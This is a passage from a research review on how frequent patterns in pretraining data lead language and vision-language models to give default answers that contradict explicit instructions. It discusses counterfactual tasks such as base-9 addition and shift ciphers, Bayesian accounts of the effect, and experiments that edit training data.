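# When Pretraining Frequency Overrides Explicit Instructions in Language and Vision Models

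## What it means for a learned default to override an instruction

Large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text, sometimes give the answer that is usual in their training text even when the request plainly calls for a different one. When this happens, a learned default has overridden the instruction. Models that also take in images make the same kind of mistake, for instance by saying a chicken has two legs when the picture shows three.

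Suppose a user asks for 27 + 62 and states that all numbers are in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which gives 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 10, so the answer is 100. In ordinary base 10 the same digits add up to 89, and a model that answers 89 has done the familiar sum instead of the one the user set. 89 is not a possible base-9 number, since it contains a 9. A model that answers 90 has carried correctly out of the first column but missed that the second column overflows too. A test that counts only right answers would mark both as wrong, but only 89 suggests that the model followed a habit from training instead of the instruction.

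### How a model arrives at an answer

A model's first and longest training phase is *pretraining*. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous collection of text, most of it from the Internet. In *post-training*, they train the model further on example answers, human preferences or rewards to teach it to follow instructions and to reason.

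In use, the model receives a *prompt*, which is the user's question and any instructions. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one (often the most probable), adds it to the text and repeats. 89 and 100 are alternative continuations of the same prompt, and the words "in base 9" affect the answer only by shifting probability from 89 to 100. Many recent models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering.

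A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of building one. Developers either pretrain a language model on text alone and then attach a component that encodes images, or they pretrain on text and images together from the start. Either way, the model learns from many sentences about what things look like, and this can influence its answer about a particular picture.

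### Defaults, priors and bias rates

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions that apply. In the worked sum *x* is the pair 27 and 62 and *w* is the number base, so *f*<sub>base 10</sub>(*x*) = 89 and *f*<sub>base 9</sub>(*x*) = 100. They use the term "default world" for the conditions that apply to most examples of a task in text collections.

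The *default answer* is the answer that is correct or usual under those common conditions. A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task whose rules, facts or picture have been changed so that the default answer is wrong. The changed version need not be new to the model. Wu and colleagues point out that base-9 addition is not a new idea, and pretraining text may well contain some of it, though it is much less common than base-10 addition.

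The *prior* of an answer is the probability the model assigns to it without the specific instruction or image. For the sum, this is the probability of 89 after "27 + 62 =" when no base is mentioned, which is presumably close to 1. A high prior is a problem only if it outweighs the instruction, as it would if 89 were still more probable than 100 after the prompt specified base 9.

A *default error* is a wrong answer that matches the default answer. To measure how often this happens, Vo and colleagues introduced the *bias rate*, the share of all answers to counterfactual items that match the default. They showed five vision-language models pictures, mostly of well-known things, with one element changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Every model scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, mean accuracy was 17.05% and the mean bias rate was 75.70%.

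In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 popular riddles, so that the plain reading gave the right answer. They report that 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from a trick reading. This figure isn't directly comparable with 75.70%, because it is a share of errors rather than of all answers. The models got 50.7% of the altered riddles right, so wrong trick readings made up roughly 45% of all their answers.

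### Four things that resemble an override

A model that fails to follow an instruction may not have understood it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define instruction following as parsing an instruction correctly and adhering to it. Only a failure to adhere counts as overriding. Researchers usually test for this with a *comprehension check*, a simpler question that shows whether the model understood the changed rule. For base 9, Wu and colleagues ask which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. GPT-4 passed 90% of these checks but got only 23.4% of the base-9 sums right.

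Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, look for understanding in the model's own written reasoning instead. They gave models mathematics problems and puzzles with altered conditions, and had a second language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflect those conditions. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when attempt *k* passes this judgement and 0 when it does not, and *c<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the final answer is correct, their score is

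Σ *c<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*,

which is accuracy among the attempts that registered the condition. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts register it and 6 of those 12 end correctly: the score is 50%, whatever happened in the other four. Neither method is airtight. A next-number question in a separate prompt shows that a model can apply base 9, not that it was doing so when it added, and the score of Jang and colleagues is only as good as the judge.

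Inability is harder to rule out. A model that cannot carry reliably in base 9 should produce varied wrong answers, such as 90, 80 and 101, whereas an override should produce 89 repeatedly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) applies this reasoning to a model playing a card game. The model restated a numerical rule that called for a raise, since 0.42 exceeds 0.167 + 0.05, but declined to raise, citing the hand's "marginal strength". If the model could not compare numbers, its errors should fall on both sides of the threshold, but almost all of them were on the cautious side. This is a good argument that the errors are systematic, though it does not show where the caution came from. The argument is weaker for the base-9 sum, because a model that cannot add in base 9 might still give 89 as its best guess, making inability look like an override. Vo and colleagues are therefore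 right to claim only that the bias rate *partially* separates bias from inability.

Refusals are easier to deal with, as long as the test reports them separately. A model that declines to work in base 9 has neither followed the instruction nor given the default answer. If a test scores refusals as wrong, they lower accuracy but don't show up in the bias rate.

The last behavior that can look like an override is sensible repair, in which a model corrects an apparent mistake and answers the question the user evidently meant. Jang and colleagues found reasoning models treating an unusual condition as a mistake. One prompt stated that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. They grant that assuming a mistake is not inherently wrong, so they added hints to the prompt,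 including an assurance that the problem contained no typographical errors. With these hints, Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with margins of roughly seven or eight points either way. It scored 75% on the original problems. Repair may therefore account for part of the failure, but probably not most of it. Assuming a mistake is more reasonable when one word of a famous riddle has been changed, which could easily be a slip of memory, than when the prompt includes a full sentence about the number base, which could hardly be a slip.

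### What a convincing test needs

We cannot distinguish these cases by accuracy on the changed items. In an invented example, four models each attempt 100 sums in base 10, 100 in base 9, and 100 comprehension checks.

| | Base 10: correct | Base 9: correct | Base 9: default errors | Base 9: other errors | Base 9: refusals | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 96 |
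| Model B | 52 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 0 | 95 |
| Model C | 99 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 94 |
| Model D | 99 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 35 |

All four models have an accuracy of 40% in base 9. Model A looks like a case of overriding, because it can add, it passes the checks, and nine in ten of its errors are the base-10 answer. Model B is bad at addition in any base. Model C mostly declines to answer. Model D makes the same errors as Model A, but it fails most of the checks, so it may never have learned what base 9 is.

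A test needs matched default and changed items; without the base-10 column, the table could not be interpreted. The items must also be able to show when a model has used the default instead of following the instruction. In base 9, 21 + 34 is 55, as in base 10, so a model could ignore the instruction and still answer correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only base-9 sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer.

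That sensible precaution conflicts with the requirement that the two versions be equally difficult. In the worked sum, neither column produces a carry in base 10, but both do in base 9. Every sum whose answer differs between the two bases must involve a carry in base 9, because if no column reaches nine, the digits add up just as they do in base 10. Base-10 sums drawn at random will include some without a carry. This imbalance cannot explain much of GPT-4's trouble, since it got every base-10 sum right without step-by-step prompting, including those with carries, but it could matter a good deal for a weaker model. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have more digits on average and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

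*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison. Models had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 takes the same procedure as undoing a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text.

Comparing models with people can show whether the changed items are hard for everybody. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to nine language models, none of them in a reasoning mode, and to 100 adults. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. The altered riddles were easier for people, so difficulty alone cannot explain the models' drop. As in the invented table, overall accuracy was nearly equal (67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people) despite the opposite patterns.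 However, the researchers excluded the few trials on which a participant already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The comparison therefore does not show how people who knew the originals by heart would do.

### What "frequency" refers to, and where else a default may come from

When a model prefers what is frequent, the frequent thing may be a task, an answer, or an association between two things, such as chickens and two legs. McCoy and colleagues count the shift of 13 as a common task and the shift of 12 as a rare one. They also note that the number 30 appears in text much more often than 29, and that GPT-4 answered 30 when it had 29 letters to count. These kinds of frequency can favour different answers. A model that answers 89 to the base-9 sum is following the more common task, or the association between these particular digits and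 their usual total. It is not favouring the more common number, because 100, the correct answer, is almost certainly more common in print than 89.

Default errors require a strong competitor, so rarity alone does not produce them either. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions about terms with a special meaning, with the definition left out of the prompt. Common words with a new meaning caused more errors than invented words, which were the rarest terms. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 44.2% of the questions about these common words wrong. The pattern is consistent with models falling back on the everyday meaning. It is evidence about priors rather than overriding, because the prompt contained no definition to override.

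Finally, a learned default need not come from pretraining. McCoy and colleagues analyzed only next-word prediction and set aside later instruction training, reasoning that the first phase is much longer. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that later training matters too. They compared models with versions that developers had trained further for long reasoning, and in most pairs the reasoning version did worse on the altered problems. On altered puzzles, DeepSeek V3 scored 66% by their measure, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1, scored 52%. The extra training came after pretraining, so word frequencies in the pretraining text cannot alone explain the difference. The cause is less clear, because R1 also writes far longer answers than V3, and Jang and colleagues did not isolate which part of the training was responsible. To trace a given override to pretraining, researchers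 would have to measure how often the default occurs in the pretraining text, or test the same model before and after post-training.

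## Why next-word prediction favours frequent answers

A model asked to add 27 + 62 in base 9 might answer 89, the base-10 sum. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever text usually comes next. They argue that the resulting preference for common text carries over to tasks with a single correct answer, where the answer's frequency should not matter.

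### The argument from Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues describe the model's job as finding the output with the highest probability given the input, written *P*(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

*P*(output | input) = *P*(input | output) × *P*(output) / *P*(input).

Because *P*(input) is the same for every candidate output, the best output is the one that maximizes *P*(input | output) × *P*(output). The prior, *P*(output), is how probable the output is as a piece of text. The likelihood, *P*(input | output), measures how well the input fits that output.

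In a shift cipher, the input is the coded message and the output is the English sentence it encodes. Each message has exactly one correct decoding, so for a perfect decoder the likelihood of every other sentence is zero. The prior then has no effect, because even a large prior multiplied by zero is zero. A network that learned the cipher from examples will rarely be that precise. It will give some likelihood to sentences that nearly fit, and the more it gives them, the more the prior affects the output. A common sentence that nearly fits can then score higher than a rare one that fits exactly.

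They claim only that the network should behave much like a system that computes these terms. Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it cannot by itself predict which mistakes a model will make. Predicting them also requires assuming that the model learns the prior well and the likelihood badly during pretraining. This seems reasonable for ciphers, since every English sentence in the training text helps the model learn ordinary English, while very few help it learn ciphers. But the assumption could be false for other tasks, and an uncertain model could also fall back on something other than the prior, such as the first option in the prompt.

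### An example in odds

The argument is easier to apply to the base-9 sum if we hold the sum fixed and treat only the instruction to use base 9 as evidence. The prior is then the probability of each answer given the sum without a stated base, whereas *P*(output) in the formula above is the probability of the answer on its own.

For two competing answers, Bayes' rule becomes

odds after the instruction = odds before the instruction × likelihood ratio,

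where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the instruction is alongside each answer. Suppose the prior favours 89 over 100 by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that, by the model's estimate, the words "in base 9" are 200 times as likely to accompany this sum when the answer is 100 as when it is 89. The odds are then 1,000 to 200, or 5 to 1 in favour of 89. If no other answer competes, 89 has a probability of about 83%. A model that always picks the most probable answer will say 89 every time, and one that samples from its probabilities will say it five times in six.

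In this example, the instruction raised the probability of 100 from 0.1% to about 17%, so a default error does not show that the model ignored the instruction. If the instruction favoured 100 by 20,000 to 1 instead, the odds would be 20 to 1 against 89, putting its probability below 5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an instruction strong enough for one question can fail on another with a stronger default.

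### Three ways for frequency to matter

In this account, *output probability* is the prior, while *task frequency*, which is how often the training text illustrates a task, affects the likelihood ratio. A model trained on few examples of base-9 addition will have learned only roughly how the base changes the answer, so the likelihood ratio will be small. A rare task with a common default answer is therefore the worst case, because the prior is strong and the evidence against it is weak.

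*Input probability* is how common a particular input is (for instance, the numbers 27 and 62). McCoy and colleagues expected it to matter less, because neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The exception is a task that depends on a fact about the specific input, such as giving a person's birthday from their name. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the training data must include it.

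They tested these predictions on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly asking for the answer without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4. The models and their accuracies are now outdated, but the argument depends on the differences between paired conditions, not on absolute accuracy.

| What varied | Task | More common version | Less common version |
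|---|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 13: at least 50% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Task frequency | Putting English into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Task frequency | Applying a linear function | (9/5)*x* + 32: 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31: 0% |
| Task frequency | Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Output probability | Decoding a shift of 13 | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable sentence: 13% |
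| Output probability | Reversing a list of words | Probable sentence: 97% | Improbable sentence: 53% |
| Input probability | Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probable sentence: 21% | Improbable sentence: 11% |
| Input probability | Giving a public figure's birthday | Often-mentioned people: 99% | Rarely mentioned people: 23% |

The probable sentences came from a news site. The researchers made the improbable sentences by replacing some words with unlikely ones and then shuffling the order. The word game Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", and its variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. The function (9/5)*x* + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while (7/5)*x* + 31 has no special use.

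The ciphers are the best evidence for an effect of task frequency. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It is hard to see why a shift of 2 would be more difficult than both 1 and 3. Shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction, so a model cannot go wrong by choosing the wrong one. Shifts of 1 and 3 lack this advantage, yet GPT-4 did even better on them than on 13.

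Most of these tests show only that models make more mistakes when the right answer is rare. To show an override, a test must also show that the wrong answer is the common one, and one further experiment addressed this. The researchers changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" They then encoded the sentences with a shift of 13. When decoding, both models gave the ordinary word more often than the one in the message. When GPT-4 could hardly decode, as with a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian account predicts this for a model with almost no information about the likelihood.

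McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found broadly the same pattern, although weaker models often scored too close to zero to show any difference. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did especially well with a shift of 13. The researchers also point out that other training objectives may have the same effects as next-word prediction. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how common an output is, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on tasks that were more common in its training.

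### How well have researchers established that frequency is the cause?

Most studies of overriding judge frequency by fame, as with well-known logos and popular riddles, rather than by counting occurrences in the training data. Fame is a good guide to which of two things is more common, but not to how much more common it is, so it cannot be used to test whether errors increase with frequency.

McCoy and colleagues could not count how often each cipher appears in GPT-4's training data, because OpenAI has not released it. Instead, they searched C4, a public collection of web pages, for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher" and checked the results by hand. This method assumes that C4 resembles GPT-4's training data, and that ciphers mentioned on more pages also have more worked examples. The counts don't perfectly match GPT-4's performance, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common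 in C4 but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. At the time, the models that were good enough to test had closed training data. The researchers also tried OLMo, whose training data is public, but it scored 0% on most of the tasks.

Common things are often easier as well. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public dataset that GPT-J's developers used for pretraining. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points.

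These gaps are large, but Razeghi and colleagues say they are not claiming that frequency causes them. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 × 30 is easier than 47 × 38 even for people. Frequency probably does explain some of the difference, since GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23, though the two numbers are almost the same size. But the study measures how accuracy varies with the input, so it does not show that the wrong answers were frequent ones.

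Reverse alphabetical order raises the same problem, because most people would find it harder too. McCoy and colleagues partially checked this by having GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). So reversing an order is not always hard for the model, though counting backward is easier than reciting the alphabet backward. McCoy and colleagues also compared two linear functions, which are better matched. When they chose inputs that gave both functions the same correct outputs, GPT-4 still got 44% right on the temperature conversion and none on the other function.

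A rare word usually takes more tokens than a common one, so a model may struggle with it because of tokenization rather than rarity itself. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that are each a single token. This suggests that tokenization causes little trouble with ordinary words, but the test did not cover the fragments that make up a coded message such as "Ygnn, kh vjga". *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) shows how to separate the two explanations by having models count the items in separate lists of common words, rare words, and random strings that take about four times as many tokens per item.

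Tests of grammar also suggest that word rarity only partly explains models' errors. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that accuracy falls sharply from frequent to rare words, but attributes the learning of grammatical patterns mainly to factors such as tokenization and model design, not to absolute word frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compares matched sentence pairs with common and rare words. Very rare words reduced average accuracy on one kind of passive sentence from 80.4% to 65.8%, but made practically no difference on sentences with causative verbs (73.8% and 74.1%). Such a large difference between constructions suggests that rarity is not harmful in itself.

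### Counting and changing the training text

With newer open models, researchers can count how often terms appear in the text a model was trained on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often pairs of terms, such as a country and its currency, appear together in OLMo's training data. This count correlated at 0.82 with how closely a simple linear rule describes the relation inside the model. Counts of the single terms correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59. For a default such as a chicken's two legs, the relevant count is therefore probably how often "chicken" and "two legs" occur together, not how often "two" occurs.

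*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026), a study of how compression and other damage affect models, examined the models' wrong answers. When a model wrongly named another capital from the test set, that capital was more frequent than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases. But a capital picked at random would be more frequent about half the time, and more often if models mostly fail on obscure capitals. In the multiple-choice version, which gives a clearer comparison, models that answered wrongly chose the most frequent of the three wrong options 48% to 62% of the time, against 33% by chance.

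Correlations like these don't show whether frequency causes the errors. To test this, researchers have to change the training text and train again. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) did this with small models, using problems that appeared with both true and false answers in known proportions. When the false answers followed one consistent rule and made up 60% of the answers, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when false answers made up 80%.

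Consistency mattered as well as frequency. With the number of corrupted steps matched, the models preferred the true answer in 74.5% of pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47.2% when the errors followed a rule. One likely reason is that random errors spread probability over many answers, while a consistent error concentrates it on one. A default answer is consistent in the same way, which makes it a strong competitor to the correct answer.

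Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied a setting closer to ordinary pretraining. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo-2 training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the more frequent name will wrongly answer France. The strategy is still reasonable, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62). When the researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, the models usually went through three stages. They first chose the more frequent name, then chose by position in the question, and finally learned to compare the sizes if the training text contained enough examples of the task.

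The researchers then selected training text in which the countries appeared about equally often. The frequency stage became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the practice examples. This is good evidence that frequency has a causal effect in small models, although, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, choosing different documents also changes their topics. They could not repeat the experiment at a larger scale, but they examined saved versions of OLMo-2 with 32 billion parameters. In the earliest one, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 variants of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where the frequent name is usually wrong.

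At this early point, the model had probably not learned to make the comparison at all, so it would be unlikely to pass a comprehension check, even though picking the frequent name for both "larger" and "smaller" questions looks like overriding. The preference for frequent names also faded with training, although it never disappeared completely in the small models. Models also went through a stage of choosing by position, which shows that an uncertain model does not always fall back on the frequent answer.

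Changing how often a model sees a form does not always have a proportionate effect either. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small older model, further on sentences with verbs that can take two forms, as in "give the book to her" and "give her the book". Tripling the frequency of a verb's conventional form changed the model's preference by 0.73 on the study's measure, while tripling that of the unconventional form changed it by only 0.29 in the other direction. If the model tracked only relative frequency, the two changes should have been about equal in size.

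In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited the pretraining data of OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They identified facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and replaced the documents it had recently trained on that mentioned both terms, here "France" and "Paris". After they retrained the model on the edited stretch of text, its accuracy on those facts fell, but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Seeing the two terms together therefore causes some of the learning, but not all of it. Earlier text may account for part of the rest, since the researchers edited only the most recent stretch.

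Their experiment on gender stereotypes is the closest of these to an override. The models had to say which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The researchers selected sentences that a model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it did not. They then swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions, and the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence narrowed in both models. Changing how often the default occurred in training weakened it, and the models relied more on the sentence itself. However, the sentences contained no explicit instruction to depart from the default, and the retraining took place early in pretraining, long before a model learns to follow instructions. To test overriding directly, researchers would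 need to change the training text in the same way and then give the finished model an instruction that contradicts the default.

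## Familiar tasks under changed rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task takes only a new prompt, so it is less expensive than retraining a model on altered text, and it works on models that have already learned to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 with eleven tasks and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. They expected a model with a general method for a task to do about as well under changed rules as under the usual ones, if the two versions were equally hard. A drop in accuracy would then show how much the model's method depends on the usual rules.

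### Eleven tasks in two versions

Besides adding two-digit numbers, the models ran and wrote Python programs, found the subject and verb of a sentence, drew conclusions from premises, located objects in a room, and drew pictures by writing code. They also worked out guitar and ukulele chords, recalled notes from famous melodies, judged chess openings, and played the card game SET.

Each prompt stated the rule that applied. For programming, the researchers invented ThonPy, a version of Python that numbers positions from 1 instead of 0. The expression "qrstu"[4] therefore gives "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. Moving a knight to f3, one of the most common first moves, is illegal in this version because the nearest knight starts on f1.

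The comprehension checks tested the same rule changes with simpler questions. For chess, the models had to name the starting squares of the knights and bishops. For ThonPy, they evaluated short expressions like the one above. The next-number check for addition used 200 numbers, only half of which required a carry, so a model that always carried would fail. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Rule | Direct answer | Step by step | Comprehension check |
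|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Base 10 (usual) | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Addition | Base 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| Addition | Base 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Addition | Base 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| Addition | Base 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| Running programs | Counting from 0 (usual) | 58.4% | 73.5% | 95.3% |
| Running programs | Counting from 1 | 18.6% | 24.8% | 78.1% |
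| Writing programs | Counting from 0 (usual) | 82.5% | – | – |
| Writing programs | Counting from 1 | 40.5% | – | – |
| Judging chess openings | Usual positions | 73.8% | 87.8% | 100.0% |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 50.0% | 53.6% | 100.0% |

The programming figures cover only cases where the new numbering changes the result. The chess test had equal numbers of legal and illegal openings, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could identify where the pieces stood but could not use their positions to judge whether the moves were legal.

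The checks are better evidence that a model understood the changed rule in some tasks than in others. In base 9, GPT-4 failed one check in ten. If it had made errors at that rate in each column of a two-column sum, it would still have got about 81% of the sums right, but it got only 23.4%. In ThonPy, imperfect understanding of the rule could explain much of the drop, because a program may look up positions many times. At 78.1% accuracy per lookup, six lookups in a row would all be correct only about 23% of the time. The other three models often failed the checks (Claude 1.3 passed only 47.5% in base 9), so their low scores are harder to interpret than GPT-4's.

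These tables report only accuracy, so they do not show how many of GPT-4's wrong base-9 answers were the base-10 sum. Other tasks give better evidence about whether the errors followed the familiar rules. When the researchers rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed all the objects in a room correctly only 6% of the time, or 9% with step-by-step reasoning. Random placement would succeed about 17% of the time, so the errors were probably systematic. GPT-4 also drew some objects upright, including a house and a penguin, when told to turn them, even though it had passed the check for these objects by drawing an extra line and turning it.

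In the logic task, the models were supposed to reason only from the premises, but they did better when the correct judgement about a conclusion matched what they had learned about the real world. This is close to a direct measurement of overriding, because prior learning affected answers that should have depended only on the prompt.

### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues conclude in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model can both reason and recite. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too. GPT-4 also got a fair number of base-9 sums right, though a model that could only recite would have no memorized answer for most of them.

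Making the sums longer also lowered accuracy in both versions. With step-by-step reasoning, going from two digits to four took GPT-4 from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues interpret the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization. The extra length alone could explain the base-9 drop, because a four-digit sum has twice as many columns in which to go wrong, and 38.6% squared is 14.9%, close to the observed 14.6%. The drop in base 16 is much steeper than this calculation predicts.

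The correlation had exceptions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was the most accurate model at locating objects under the usual compass directions, but its accuracy also fell the most when the directions changed. PaLM-2 was less accurate under the usual directions, but its accuracy fell much less. A high score on the usual version of a task is therefore a fair guide to a model's general ability, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will handle a particular change.

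### Newer models

All these scores date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10. The numbers had up to ten digits, and the base-7 prompts stated when to carry. Within 32 attempts, every model solved every base-10 addition problem. The models did worst on base-7 multiplication, out of the four combinations of base and operation, leaving 40% of problems unsolved on average.

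The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% within 32 attempts. A low score on one attempt does not show that a model cannot do the task. An 8% chance of success on each attempt would alone produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so their results do not show whether the base-10 answer was the usual mistake.

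Newer models also make mistakes in ordinary addition. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Misaligned digits and missed carries accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. The carrying errors looked largely random. Models probably make some of these same errors in unusual bases, so a test of long sums in base 7 needs equally long sums in base 10 for comparison.

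*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) provides the closest recent programming results. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect at working out what a program would do after a stated change, but scored below 50% when they also had to infer something hidden from an earlier result. The near-perfect scores are mildly encouraging because the first task is more like following a changed rule. However, changing one value in a program is a smaller departure than changing the counting rule for the whole language.

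### Combining a changed fact with stored knowledge

Base-9 addition changes a rule throughout a problem, but often a prompt changes only one fact and the model must keep using everything else it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still recalling that the tower is in Paris.

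GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question followed a premise that confirmed, added to, contradicted or had nothing to do with what the model had already learned. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 examples with written reasoning.

| Premise | Example | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
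| Adds new information | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 nearly perfect | Higher than GPT-4o before |

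Fine-tuning helped a lot when the premise added something new, but very little when it contradicted what the model knew. Yamin and colleagues conclude that strong stored beliefs are the main obstacle. The results only partly support this, because guessing also scores 50% on yes-or-no questions, and a model that always used stored knowledge would have scored zero if the premise and stored knowledge had always pointed to opposite answers. The researchers describe the answers as going back and forth between the premise and stored knowledge.

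Some of the questions also have debatable answers. A model could apply the premise that rain makes deserts expand and still answer that heavy rain is not good for cacti. The standard prompt invited models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which makes that answer more reasonable. Some of the errors on contradictory premises may therefore come from different interpretations of the question.

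Commercial models go through post-training that rewards factual accuracy, and this may make them reluctant to accept false premises. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. The models learned single links, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and how to combine two links to reach a new conclusion. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed link, dividing the examples equally among three kinds:

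- The premise changed the first link: if Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
- The premise changed the second link, as in the Eiffel Tower question.
- The premise was irrelevant: if New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

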